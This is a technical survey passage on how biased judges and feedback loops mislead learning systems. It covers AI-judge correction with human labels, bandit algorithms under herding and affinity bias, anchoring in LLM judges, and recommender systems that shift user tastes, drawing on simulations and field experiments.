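Frankel and colleagues correct an AI judge without modelling the causes of its bias. Some pairs have both human and AI labels, and the gap between the two shows how far the AI labels would push the reward model in the wrong direction. With few human labels this estimate is noisy, so the method applies only part of the correction. If AI labels are unlimited, the best share to apply is

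$$\frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n},$$

where $B$ is the size of the bias, $n$ is the number of human labels, and $S$ is the part of their noise that AI labels can't predict. For $B = 0.1$ and $S = 1$, the share is 50% with 100 human labels and 99% with 10,000. A developer with few human labels thus accepts some bias in exchange for less noise.

The calculation assumes that the human-labelled and AI-labelled pairs are random draws from the same collection. In the citation example, a human-labelled sample with equal numbers of medical and cooking questions would show no average bias, so the correction would not remove the +0.06 average bias in a batch that is 80% medical. The developer could avoid this by asking people to label a random sample of the selected batch.

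Human labels serve as the known-answer queries here, but they measure only what people prefer. If voters like long answers as much as the judge does, $\delta$ is zero for that preference and neither method will remove it. That is the right result if the target is human preference, but it can be a biased consensus if the target is the medical quality of an answer. Du and colleagues acknowledge that human votes may contain biases specific to the voters.

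### Judges of unknown reliability

Tang, Zhou and Huang (2025), in *Tackling Biased Evaluators in Dueling Bandits*, consider a program that repeatedly picks two options, asks one of several judges which is better, and tries to settle on the best option. Each judge has a reliability $\eta$, the chance of reporting the true winner of a comparison. If A truly wins with probability $p$, the judge reports a win for A with probability

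$$r = \eta p + (1-\eta)(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $\eta = 0.8$, A appears to win 62% of the time. A program that knows $\eta$ can reverse the distortion:

$$p = \frac{r-(1-\eta)}{2\eta-1} = \frac{0.62-0.2}{0.6} = 0.7.$$

A judge with a reliability of 20% is as useful as one with a reliability of 80%, because the program can reverse the answers. Only a judge at exactly 50% provides no information.

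This bias is simpler than a preference for citations because it affects every pair in the same way. If all the judges were equally reliable, and better than chance, their answers would understate the differences between options but preserve their order. The order can change when reliability varies. Suppose A truly beats C 80% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. If a judge who is 60% reliable compares A with C, A appears to win 56% of the time. If a judge who is 90% reliable compares B with C, B appears to win 66% of the time and so looks better than A.

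When each judge's reliability is known, the program can correct for it and keep testing options that might still be the best. Tang and colleagues prove that the program's average loss per round then shrinks towards zero, so it doesn't lock in a worse option.

When the judges' reliabilities are unknown, the program alternates between estimating the win rates from the reliabilities and the reliabilities from the win rates. But reversing every win rate and every reliability would fit the answers equally well, as in the two worlds of A and B. The program therefore needs a good starting point, such as the assumption that most judges are better than chance.

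The guarantee for unknown reliability includes an extra term for errors in these estimates, and the average loss is sure to shrink to zero only if the errors become rare. Tang and colleagues report that the two versions of the method reduced the loss in experiments by up to 86.9% compared with other algorithms. A few queries with known answers would give the program a safer starting point.

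## Bandit algorithms whose judges are swayed by past results

The judges in the previous section had the same biases however many answers the developer collected. But many judges can see others' ratings before giving their own, as shoppers can with a product's star rating. Earlier answers then affect both which option a program tries next and how the judges rate it.

### Regret and the upper-confidence-bound rule

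In a *bandit problem*, such as the earlier choice between an old tool that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 60% of the time, a program sees only the results of the options it picks. *Regret* is how much the program loses, on average, compared with choosing the best option every time. If $\theta^*$ is the success rate of the best option and $\theta_t$ is that of the option the program picks in round $t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

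$$R(T) = T\theta^* - E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\theta_t\right].$$

Using the old tool for 10,000 rounds gives a regret of 1,000 missed successes. Regret is *linear* if it grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and *sublinear* if the average loss per round shrinks to zero. A program that locks in a worse option in a fixed share of its runs has linear regret. A program that picks a tool by coin flip in every round also has linear regret, but it has not locked in a wrong answer, because its records would soon show which tool is better.

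The *upper-confidence-bound rule*, or UCB, avoids the mistake of the developer who gave up on the new tool too soon. It gives each option a score,

$$\text{average result} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}},$$

where $t$ is the current round and $n$ is how often the program has tried that option, and picks the option with the highest score. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains that an option can score highly for two reasons: its results are good, or the program has hardly tried it. The second term keeps growing while an option is neglected. Even if the new tool failed on its first 40 attempts, its score would pass the old tool's known 50% by round 149, and the program would try it again.

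With honest judges, UCB's regret grows only in proportion to $\ln T$, so going from a thousand rounds to a million roughly doubles it. *Conformal bandits* (2025) describes the classic result that no rule that works well in general can do better than logarithmic growth.

### Judges who lean towards the average rating

*Bandit Learning with Biased Human Feedback* (Tang and Ho, 2019) examines what happens when the judges are not independent. It cites an experiment on an online forum, where posts given an upvote as soon as they appeared were more likely to receive others. *Contextual Bandit with Herding Effects* (2024) cites other controlled experiments on this effect, known as *herding*, in which people gave higher ratings after seeing higher ones.

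In Tang and Ho's models, a platform shows each user one item, such as a video. The user has a good experience with probability $\theta$, the item's quality, and then approves or disapproves. The platform aims to give users good experiences but observes only their ratings.

In the first model, the chance of approval is $F(\theta,\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the share of earlier ratings that were approvals. Suppose users give equal weight to quality and to the average rating, so that $F = 0.5\theta + 0.5\rho$. When an item with $n$ ratings gets another, the expected change in its average is

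$$\frac{F(\theta,\rho)-\rho}{n+1}.$$

If $\theta$ is 0.6 and the average is 80%, the next user approves with probability 70%, so the average tends to fall. If the average is 40%, the next user approves with probability 50%, so it tends to rise. The average has no tendency to move only at 60%, which is called a *fixed point*. Each new rating moves the average less than the one before, but the sum of the new ratings' weights, $\frac12+\frac13+\frac14+\dots$, grows without limit, so the average can recover from any start. Tang and Ho prove that the average settles at a single fixed point if raising it by one point always raises the next user's chance of approval by less than one point.

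In this example the fixed point equals the true quality, so herding only slows learning, though it can slow it a lot. Halving the error takes four times as many ratings with honest users, and about 32 times as many if users give the average a weight of 80%.

Other kinds of herding move the fixed point. If $F = 0.4\theta + 0.5\rho + 0.05$, the average settles at $0.8\theta + 0.1$, so an item of quality 0.9 ends up rated 82%. A platform that knows $F$ can convert 82% back into 0.9. Even without the conversion, the long-run ratings rank the items correctly, because a better item has a higher fixed point.

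Tang and Ho's algorithm does this conversion in every round and then applies UCB, with a larger bonus for uncertainty because the ratings settle more slowly. They prove that its regret is sublinear. The platform has to know $F$ at least approximately. They suggest learning it from market research or from experiments that compare users' real experiences with their ratings, and these comparisons serve as known-answer queries.

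Stronger herding can produce several fixed points. Suppose

$$F = 0.2\theta + 0.8(3\rho^2-2\rho^3).$$

The expression in brackets exaggerates majorities, turning 70% into 78% and 90% into 97%. An item of quality 0.5 can now settle at about 15% or about 85%, depending on early luck. One of quality 0.55 can settle at 17%, so the worse item may end up with a far higher rating. Random selection would not prevent this, but a platform can still correct for it if $F$ is known, because only an item of quality 0.55 could settle at 17%. Tang and Ho could not establish how quickly the ratings settle in such cases, and their algorithm requires that rate.

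A platform can also change what users see. In *Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems*, Chen (2024) identifies ways to average past ratings and choose which reviews to display so that ratings converge to the opinion of the whole user population despite herding. That opinion still includes any biases the users share.

### A pull that grows with the number of ratings

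People often trust an average of 1,000 ratings more than an average of five. In Tang and Ho's second model, each user treats the earlier ratings as evidence and gives their own experience the weight of $m$ ratings. After $n$ ratings with an average of $\rho$, the chance of approval is

$$\frac{m\theta+n\rho}{m+n}.$$

This is a *Pólya urn*, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same color. Let white stand for approval and black for disapproval, and start with $m\theta$ white balls and $m(1-\theta)$ black ones. (The numbers needn't be whole if we treat them as weights.) After $n$ draws, $n\rho$ of which were white, the urn holds $m\theta+n\rho$ white balls out of $m+n$, so the formula above gives the chance that the next ball is white.

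For an item of quality 0.6 with $m = 2$, the urn starts with 1.2 white balls and 0.8 black ones. The first user approves with probability 60%. The second approves with probability 2.2/3, or 73%, if the first did, and 1.2/3, or 40%, if the first did not.

An early run of luck like this never washes out. If the item has 80 approvals after 100 ratings, the next user approves with probability 81.2/102, or 79.6%. In the first model, with equal weights, the probability would be 70%, and the average would soon come down. Here the expected change in the average is

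$$\frac{m(\theta-\rho)}{(m+n)(n+1)},$$

which shrinks roughly as $1/n^2$ instead of $1/n$. The sum of $1/n^2$ is finite, so there is a limit to how far the average can recover. Starting from 80 approvals out of 100, all future ratings together are expected to lower it by only 0.4 percentage points.

Tang and Ho prove that the long-run average follows a beta distribution with parameters $m\theta$ and $m(1-\theta)$, in this case Beta(1.2, 0.8). Its mean is 0.6 and its standard deviation is

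$$\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{m+1}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.24}{3}} \approx 0.28.$$

The rating therefore converges in each run, but to a random value. In about 36% of runs, an item that gives most users a good experience ends up with more disapprovals than approvals. In those runs, the record would show a biased consensus, a stable rating based on arbitrarily many users.

### Why no selection rule can fix this

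The full sequence of ratings is no more informative than their average, because the order of the ratings contains no information. An approval followed by a disapproval has probability $0.6 \times 0.8/3 = 0.16$, and a disapproval followed by an approval has probability $0.4 \times 1.2/3 = 0.16$. Reordering a longer sequence also leaves its probability unchanged.

The urn therefore produces exactly the same sequences, with the same probabilities, as a simpler process in which one number is drawn from Beta(1.2, 0.8) and every user then approves independently with that probability. Endless ratings would determine this number precisely, but they provide no information about quality beyond what the number itself provides. Measured by Fisher information, that is only about as much as 3.4 ratings from users who haven't seen any earlier ones.

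A second item, of quality 0.5, has a long-run rating that follows Beta(1, 1), so it is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 100%. It finishes above the better item in 40% of runs. A platform might know that one item has quality 0.6 and the other 0.5, and that each is equally likely to be the better one. Even after endless ratings of both, its best choice is the item with the higher rating, and that choice is wrong 40% of the time. Any program therefore loses at least $0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.04$ good experiences per round on average, and its regret is linear.

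Tang and Ho prove the general result by adding up the Fisher information in successive ratings. The total stays below a fixed limit however many ratings the platform collects, so no estimate of quality can become arbitrarily accurate. Therefore, no algorithm can have sublinear regret in general.

This result holds for every selection rule, because a rule only decides which urn the next draw comes from. Choosing items at random or giving them equal attention would leave the long-run ratings just as unreliable. The harm does depend on $m$. If users gave their own experience the weight of 50 earlier ratings instead of two, the worse item would finish ahead in only about 15% of runs.

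Tang and Ho describe a case with higher stakes. A police department sends officers to areas with high reported crime, and officers stop more people in areas where earlier patrols reported a lot of crime. If the reports follow the second model, the department can't work out the true crime rates from them and may keep making unfair decisions about where to patrol.

### Hiding the record

The impossibility result assumes that every judge sees the record, but the platform can hide it. Tang and Ho propose hiding the earlier ratings from the first $T^\alpha$ of $T$ users, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, while the program picks items with ordinary UCB. The program then shows everyone else the item it picked most often, along with that item's record. If users who see no record give unbiased ratings, the regret is sublinear.

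The hidden stage can involve just a tiny share of users. With a million users and $\alpha = 0.5$, the platform hides the record from 1,000 of them. If it split those users evenly between items of quality 0.6 and 0.5, the better item would come out ahead about 99.9% of the time, compared with 60% after infinitely many ratings from users who see the record.

Tang and Ho call this a toy example, and its main assumption is strong. Hiding the ratings removes herding but leaves other biases, such as a user's consistent preference for flashy videos.

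When the judge is a language model, a developer can hide past results by leaving them out of the prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested how including an earlier score affects the judge. They asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. Some prompts said that the text was a revision and included an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below 4.

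Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt contained this information. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points and its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points, while Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear effect. In the one model and task used to test remedies, neither a warning to disregard the information nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the total effect. So leaving out the earlier score seems safer than asking the judge to ignore it. However, the prompts with an earlier score also called the text a revision, which may account for part of the effect.

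The models did not behave quite as Tang and Ho assume. Closer tests on a few of them suggested that whether there was a low score mattered much more than how low it was. Lock-in is still possible with such judges, because a low score that a text gets by bad luck can count against every later revision.

### When choosing an option makes it look better

A judge can also be swayed by how often a program has chosen an option, whatever the ratings were. In *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback*, Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann (2025) study this with a model of hiring. Interviewers tend to favor people like themselves, and the people they hire become interviewers. Each option is a group of candidates defined by a trait, such as their skills. Hiring more people from one group makes that group look better and all the others slightly worse, although nobody's true ability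 changes.

If group $i$ has a true average value of $\mu_i$, the committee's average rating of its members is

$$\mu_i \times f(\text{group } i\text{'s share of the committee}),$$

where $f$ never decreases as the share grows. The share includes the committee's founding members, so a group can start with an advantage. In the simplest version, $f$ is just the share itself.

Suppose group A has a true value of 0.9 and group B has 0.8. When each makes up half of the committee, A gets an average rating of 0.45 and B gets 0.40, which is the right order. But if B makes up 60%, B gets 0.48 and A gets 0.36. The order switches when A's share falls below 8/17, or about 47%. A program that follows the ratings will then hire more people from B, which raises B's ratings further.

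UCB's bonus for neglected options does not prevent this. If A's share is close to zero, UCB will still try A about 43 times in a million rounds. An honest committee would soon notice that the people from A are excellent, but this one rates them close to zero because hardly anyone on it resembles them.

To prove that UCB can have linear regret, Faw and colleagues use these two groups, starting with 10 members from A and about two million from B. They compare this committee with an imaginary one whose average ratings are fixed at 0.7% for A and 79.3% for B. As long as A's share stays below about 0.8%, the real committee rates A lower and B higher than the imaginary one does. They match the random outcomes in the two cases and show that UCB picks A no more often with the real committee than with the imaginary one.

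A standard result for UCB with fixed ratings implies that A's share of the choices will probably stay below 0.8%. If it does, the same is true with the real committee, so A is never chosen often enough to get fair ratings. With probability at least 99%, UCB picks B in at least 99% of rounds, and its regret is at least 9.8% of the number of rounds.

That starting point is extreme, but Faw and colleagues explain that UCB also has linear regret from small or even favorable ones. There is some fixed chance that B does well by luck in the early rounds while A does badly, giving B a large enough lead. In simulations with true values of 0.4 and 0.6, UCB and two other standard algorithms sometimes picked the worse option most of the time, even when the better one had a head start.

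A program that knows $f$ could remove the bias by dividing each rating by $f$, but this amplifies noise most for the options it has rarely chosen. If an option's share is 1%, the division multiplies its ratings by 100 and the variance of their noise by 10,000.

### Giving every option a turn

Faw and colleagues show that a simple method, *round-robin trials with elimination*, solves the problem without knowing $f$. The program works in stages:

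1. It picks each remaining option in turn, the same number of times.
2. It averages the ratings that each option received during that stage.
3. It drops any option whose average is too far below the best one. The allowed gap is 1/2 in the first stage, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, and the stages get longer so that smaller gaps become reliable.

The program picks the options equally often, so their shares become nearly equal and the bias multiplies all their ratings by nearly the same factor. The ratings then rank the options in the same order as their true values.

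An initial advantage takes time to fade. If the committee starts with 10 members from A and 100 from B, and the program alternates between the groups, A gets higher ratings only after 1,420 rounds. A program that eliminated the lower-rated group before then would lock in B, the wrong group, which is why the early stages allow such large gaps in ratings. The proof also requires a run long enough for the initial imbalance to become unimportant, so it wouldn't cover a start of 10 members against two million in any realistic run.

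The schedule in the proof is very conservative. With true values of 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B, equal starting shares and a run of ten million rounds, the program would alternate between A and B for about 1.8 million rounds, then pick A every time.

Here the selection rule causes the lock-in, since with the same judges UCB settles on the wrong option and round-robin trials identify the right one. Choosing at random would also equalize the shares and reveal the better option, but it would keep picking the worse one half the time. Equalizing the shares works in the hiring model because the bias depends only on the shares, which the program controls. Showing items equally often doesn't help in Tang and Ho's second model, because the bias there depends on luck in each item's own ratings, which can still differ between items.

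No rule can avoid all of the extra regret. With ten groups of equal size, ratings are a tenth of the true values, so a true gap of 0.1 looks like a gap of 0.01 and takes about 100 times as many ratings to detect. Faw and colleagues prove that with $K$ options and this simple form of bias, every rule that reliably achieves sublinear regret must have roughly $K^2$ times the usual regret, apart from logarithmic factors, even when the bias is known exactly. But the regret still grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, so the bias slows learning but doesn't prevent it.

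The method requires knowing the number of rounds in advance, and Faw and colleagues say it is unclear whether any rule can succeed without that information. They also caution against applying the model to groups defined by sensitive attributes, because it assumes that some groups really are better than others.

### Judges whose errors shrink over time

Judges may also get better with practice. Someone who has used a writing assistant for months probably has a clearer idea of what they like than a new user does. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, study a program that shows a user two answers in each round and learns which one the user prefers. The chance that the user picks answer $a$ over answer $a'$ depends on

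$$\mu(a)-\mu(a')+c_t,$$

where $\mu$ is the true value of an answer to the user and $c_t$ is the user's error in round $t$. The error can depend on the two answers in any way, but its size is at most $Ct^{-s}$, where $C$ is a constant and $s$ is how fast the errors shrink. If $s = 1$, the largest possible error after 100 rounds is a hundredth of what it was at first. If $s = 0$, the errors need never shrink.

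They prove that for some users, every program has a regret of at least the order of

$$d\,\max\left(\sqrt{T},\,T^{1-s}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions along which answers can vary. The program can't avoid this even if it knows $s$. When $s$ is at least 1/2, the first term is the larger one, and the errors do not make the bound any worse than it is for a user who makes none. With $s = 1/4$, the regret grows as $T^{0.75}$, which is worse but still sublinear. If the errors never shrink, $s$ is 0 and the regret grows in proportion to $T$, so it is linear for every selection rule.

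A simplified version of their argument shows why. Suppose an assistant can write in any style from $-0.3$, very formal, to $0.3$, very casual. The user's ideal style is one of these two extremes, and the assistant doesn't know which. If the ideal is $\theta$, style $a$ has a value of $\theta a - a^2/2$. The true difference in value between two styles is therefore

$$\theta(a-a') - \frac{a^2-a'^2}{2}.$$

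Only the first term depends on which extreme the user likes. If the user's error is $-\theta(a-a')$, it cancels that term exactly, and both kinds of user make the same choices whichever pairs the assistant shows. The assistant therefore can't tell them apart, as with the two worlds that no query can distinguish. Both kinds of user will seem to like a neutral style best, although neither does. An assistant that settles on the neutral style loses 0.045 in every round, and no other policy does better on average over the two kinds of user.

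The errors in this example can be as large as 0.18, four times the loss per round. Smaller errors can hide only smaller differences between users, and the loss shrinks in proportion, so the total regret depends on how quickly the errors shrink.

Cheng and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, when the value function has a single, well-defined peak. It compares its current answer with a slightly altered copy and uses the result to adjust the answer. If the errors shrink slowly, it takes smaller steps, so that a few misleading choices can't move the answer far. But choosing the right step size requires knowing $s$. They note that if there is no limit on the total error, and the errors can depend on the options shown, every algorithm has linear regret in some case.

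The lower bound describes the worst case, and many permanent errors do less damage. For example, a program can correct for a judge who misreports every comparison with the same known probability, even though that bias never shrinks. But a developer can't conclude from consistent answers that a judge's errors are correctable or shrinking. The user who seems to prefer a neutral style could give consistent answers forever. Repeating queries with known answers over time would provide better evidence.

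## Recommender systems that learn from what they showed

A recommender system chooses which videos, products or posts a person sees, trains on their reactions, and then chooses again. It resembles a bandit algorithm in which the user is the judge and each item on the screen is a query. Users can't click on things they never see, so their reactions cover only what the system chose.

This loop can go wrong in two ways. Users' tastes may stay the same while the system has much more data on some items than on others. Or the feed may change the tastes themselves while the system is trying to estimate them. More accurate data can fix the first problem but may speed up the second.

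### Correcting for unequal exposure

Suppose a site shows one video on each of 100 visits, picking A with probability 90% and B with probability 10%. It shows A 90 times and gets 45 clicks, and it shows B 10 times and gets 6. A has far more clicks, but B has the higher click rate, 60% against 50%.

A site that ranks videos by total clicks will keep favoring A. If these are the true click rates, every further 100 visits add about 45 clicks to A and 6 to B, so A's lead grows and the site locks in the worse video. If the site showed both equally often, A would get about 25 clicks per 100 visits and B about 30. Users click honestly, but the site compares total clicks for videos it chose to show unequally often.

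*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) corrects for this by reweighting the data, as Farquhar and colleagues do. It divides each observed reaction by its *propensity*, the probability that the system would observe it. Here A scores 45/0.9 = 50 and B scores 6/0.1 = 60. These scores estimate how many clicks each video would have got if the site had shown it on all 100 visits.

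To see why this works, suppose a reaction is worth $\delta$ and the system observes it with probability $P$. Its average contribution is

$$P \times \frac{\delta}{P} + (1-P) \times 0 = \delta,$$

which doesn't depend on $P$, provided that $P$ is above zero.

Users also make the data one-sided by rating mostly films they like. Schnabel and colleagues tested the correction on a partly artificial set of film ratings in which they knew every rating but revealed only 5%, with high ratings overrepresented. They compared two prediction methods that wrongly gave five stars to the same number of films, the first to films that users would give one star and the second to films that users would give four. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. A plain average over the revealed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse method looked better, because the data included few of the one-star ratings.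 The weighted averages matched the true errors to three decimal places.

The correction makes estimates noisier. Each click on B counts ten times, so if the site repeated the 100 visits, B's score would typically vary by about 24 in either direction, compared with 5.5 for A. B's score of 60 against A's 50 is therefore weak evidence that B is better.

The propensities must also be right. If a site draws videos at random, its operators know them, but if users choose what to watch and rate, someone has to estimate them. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, calls checking such estimates in complex cases an open problem.

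### Items that the system never shows

If the site never shows a third video, C, it has no clicks on C to weight. The data would look the same whether everyone would love C or nobody would, so the site has to show C at least occasionally to find out.

A short-video platform accidentally found a similar blind spot. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe a campaign of videos in which celebrities urged people to go to bed. The platform raised the videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, the group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its overall use by 2.18%, compared with other users. The effect lasted for weeks after the platform removed the boost.

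Luo and colleagues think the system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content. It therefore showed those users little of it and got too few reactions to justify changing its recommendations, a state they call an "inaction zone". The campaign forced the system to explore, and it kept recommending related videos afterwards. As evidence, they cite changes in the feed's content and differences between users. But a week of celebrity videos might also create a taste for them, which would raise use too.

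### Retraining on the system's own data

The loop can also do harm when tastes are fixed and new items keep getting some exposure. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users. In each round, ten new items appeared and each user picked one item. Users had a good idea of what they would like, but they favored items near the top of the list. A user picked the tenth item over the first only if it seemed more than 6.3 times as valuable.

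The researchers compared six systems, including one that ranked items by popularity, one that recommended at random and an ideal one that knew every user's true tastes. In one version, the systems trained once, after 50 rounds, and then ran for 50 more. In another, they first trained after 10 rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90, using data that their own recommendations had influenced.

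Chaney and colleagues measured how alike users' choices became by dividing the number of items two users had both chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. Two users with ten items each and five in common would score 5/15, or 33%. The choices of people with similar tastes should overlap somewhat, so the researchers compared each system with the ideal one.

When the systems trained only once, the overlap between similar users' choices was slightly too high at first and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, the overlap kept growing beyond the ideal under every system except the random one, and users got no matching benefit. Users who got the least value from their choices generally had the most excess overlap.

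The systems that retrained also began recommending 40 rounds earlier, with a fifth as much initial data, so retraining is not the only difference between the two versions. But the users were the same under all six systems, so the excess overlap must come from what the systems recommended. In a preliminary test, weighting the data made users better off and reduced the overlap, as we would expect if one-sided data were the cause.

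### When exposure changes the taste

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, drop the assumption that tastes are fixed. In their simulation, a user's interest in an item is a number $\mu$, and the user clicks on it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$. A click raises the interest by $\delta$, and seeing the item without clicking lowers it by $\delta$. The expected change per showing is therefore

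$$\delta\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-\mu}} - 1\right).$$

When $\mu$ is 0, the user clicks half the time and the interest does not change on average. When $\mu$ is 0.5, the user clicks 62% of the time and the interest rises by 0.24$\delta$ on average. When $\mu$ is 2, the average rise is 0.76$\delta$. Negative interest falls in the same way. A small initial preference or dislike therefore tends to grow, and it never settles, unlike the average rating in a Pólya urn.

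Jiang and colleagues call an interest *weakly degenerate* if it eventually passes every limit, even if it comes back in between. Apart from a technical condition, this requires only that the interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain threshold and some chance of falling when it is below. An interest that rose or fell by coin flip would qualify. An interest is *strongly degenerate* if it goes to plus or minus infinity and does not keep coming back. This is certain if the steps also have a maximum size and extreme interests become more extreme, on average, by at least some fixed amount per showing.

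Interest goes to infinity only for items with a positive $\delta$. If $\delta$ is negative, a click reduces the interest, as when someone tires of a song, and the interest tends to return towards zero. The researchers drew each item's $\delta$ at random from between −0.01 and 0.01, so their conclusion that interest in every item would go to infinity is wrong for the items with a negative $\delta$.

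A simpler version of the model, in which each showing multiplies the interest by $1+k$, illustrates the same point. After 50 showings, an interest of 1 grows to 117 if $k$ is 0.1 and shrinks to 0.005 if $k$ is −0.1. We can't learn from the theorems which kind of interest people have. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) cites psychological work suggesting that people return to a baseline opinion after temporary changes, and models users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their tastes.

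### Exploration and new items

If exposure does strengthen an interest, random selection can slow the drift but will not prevent it. Jiang and colleagues compared five systems that each showed five out of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Interests changed most slowly under random selection, faster under UCB, and faster again under Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible click rate for each item and shows the items with the highest draws. They changed even faster under a system that knew the user's interests exactly and showed the top five, and fastest under one that knew every $\delta$ and showed the five items with the largest values.

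So a more accurate system can make runaway interest worse, and so can a small amount of exploration. When the researchers added a little noise to the system that knew the user's interests, the drift sped up, because the noise sometimes brought in items that reinforced themselves faster than the original top five. Adding more noise then slowed the drift.

A growing supply of items can limit how often the user sees each one. With 100 items and five showings per step, the average item appears 250 times in 5,000 steps. If five new items arrive at every step, there are always more items than showings, so the system could show each item at most once. If the supply grows more slowly than the number of showings, some items have to appear more and more often.

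But new items help only if the system shows them. In the simulations, the two systems with perfect knowledge kept pushing interests to extremes no matter how fast the supply grew. UCB, which tries every new item before repeating old ones, largely stopped the drift.

### Estimating and penalizing the change

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that developers should predict how a system would change users' tastes before deploying it. They train a neural network on records of what earlier systems showed and what users chose. The network predicts each user's next tastes, and an assumed rule turns those tastes into predicted choices, which the developer can check against real ones. The developer then runs the new system on simulated users and tracks how their tastes change.

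They tested this on simulated users whose true tastes they knew. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to keep engaged. A system trained to maximize long-term engagement moved nearly everyone towards those tastes. A system that considered only the next choice also moved users towards them, but less.

The researchers scored the users' choices by their tastes at the time, by their initial tastes and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. They then trained another long-term system to maximize the sum of the three scores.

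| System | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Users of the unpenalized long-term system ended up choosing things that had no value to them by their initial tastes. The penalized system avoided this, as we would expect, since the researchers trained it on the same scores they used to judge it. It got about 30% less engagement than the unpenalized system, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but that a company might not accept.

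These systems had trained on the artificial users themselves. When the researchers instead trained the unpenalized system on the network's predictions, the network estimated that system's total score at 7.17, but the true score was 3.36. For the penalized system, the estimate was 15.15 and the true score was 15.52. So the network ranked the systems correctly but greatly underestimated the harm from the worse one. A developer with real users would have no true scores to check the estimates against.

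### Experiments with real viewers

Chaney and Stewart later helped run a much larger test with people. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 Americans on a website that looked like YouTube. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next one from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. For some participants, two of the recommendations shared the last video's political leaning and two opposed it. For others, three shared it and one opposed it.

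The slanted feed changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. Compared with the balanced feed, it raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12 points. On a scale of opinion from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), nearly all the effects were indistinguishable from zero, although the experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. The exceptions were in the third experiment, where the slanted feed made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 and moderates who started with a conservative video more conservative by 0.05.

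In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed series of videos, and whether the videos became more extreme made no detectable difference to their opinions.

Participants watched for 23 minutes on average. The recommendations followed each person's last choice, but the system didn't retrain on anyone's clicks or use their viewing history. The experiments are therefore good evidence about the effects of short exposure to a slanted feed, but they don't test the full feedback loop that Chaney and colleagues simulated.

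A longer experiment did find an effect on opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of the social network X to one of its two feeds for seven weeks in 2023. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered posts and added some from other accounts.

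Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose from 19.6% to 25.2%. Switching the algorithm off for people who had been using it had no detectable effect. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

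Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the effect persists because of the accounts people follow. Users who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if those users went back to the chronological feed. This could explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no effect on political attitudes. It would also be a form of lock-in, since switching the algorithm off would not undo its earlier influence on which accounts users follow.

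However, the experiment never switched the algorithm on and then off for the same person. The two groups had also chosen their original feeds themselves, so they may differ in how easily a feed influences them. The researchers found that the results held after adjusting for age, education and other known differences, but they can't rule out unknown ones.

The change on X also differs from the runaway interests in Jiang and colleagues' model. The algorithm showed more conservative material to Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, instead of moving each group further in its own direction, and Democrats' views hardly changed.

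### Why simulations and experiments differ

Duration explains part of the difference. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, five clicks raise an interest by at most 0.05, which would increase a click rate of 50% to only 51.2%. An experiment as short as the YouTube one would probably miss this, even though a positive $\delta$ makes runaway interest certain in the long run. But the researchers chose the step size themselves, so the simulation can't show how long the same change would take in a real person. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes the general trade-off: online experiments observe real behavior but are short and limited by what platforms allow, while simulations can run for as long as researchers like but depend on the researchers' assumptions.

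The studies also measure different things. Simulations usually track choices or interests, and the YouTube experiments found clear effects on choices too. Opinions may respond differently, and the results from X suggest that some are harder to change than others. Immediate reactions may be easier to change than lasting attitudes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents than tweets in chronological order did. On X, seven weeks with the algorithm had no detectable effect on people's general feelings about the parties.

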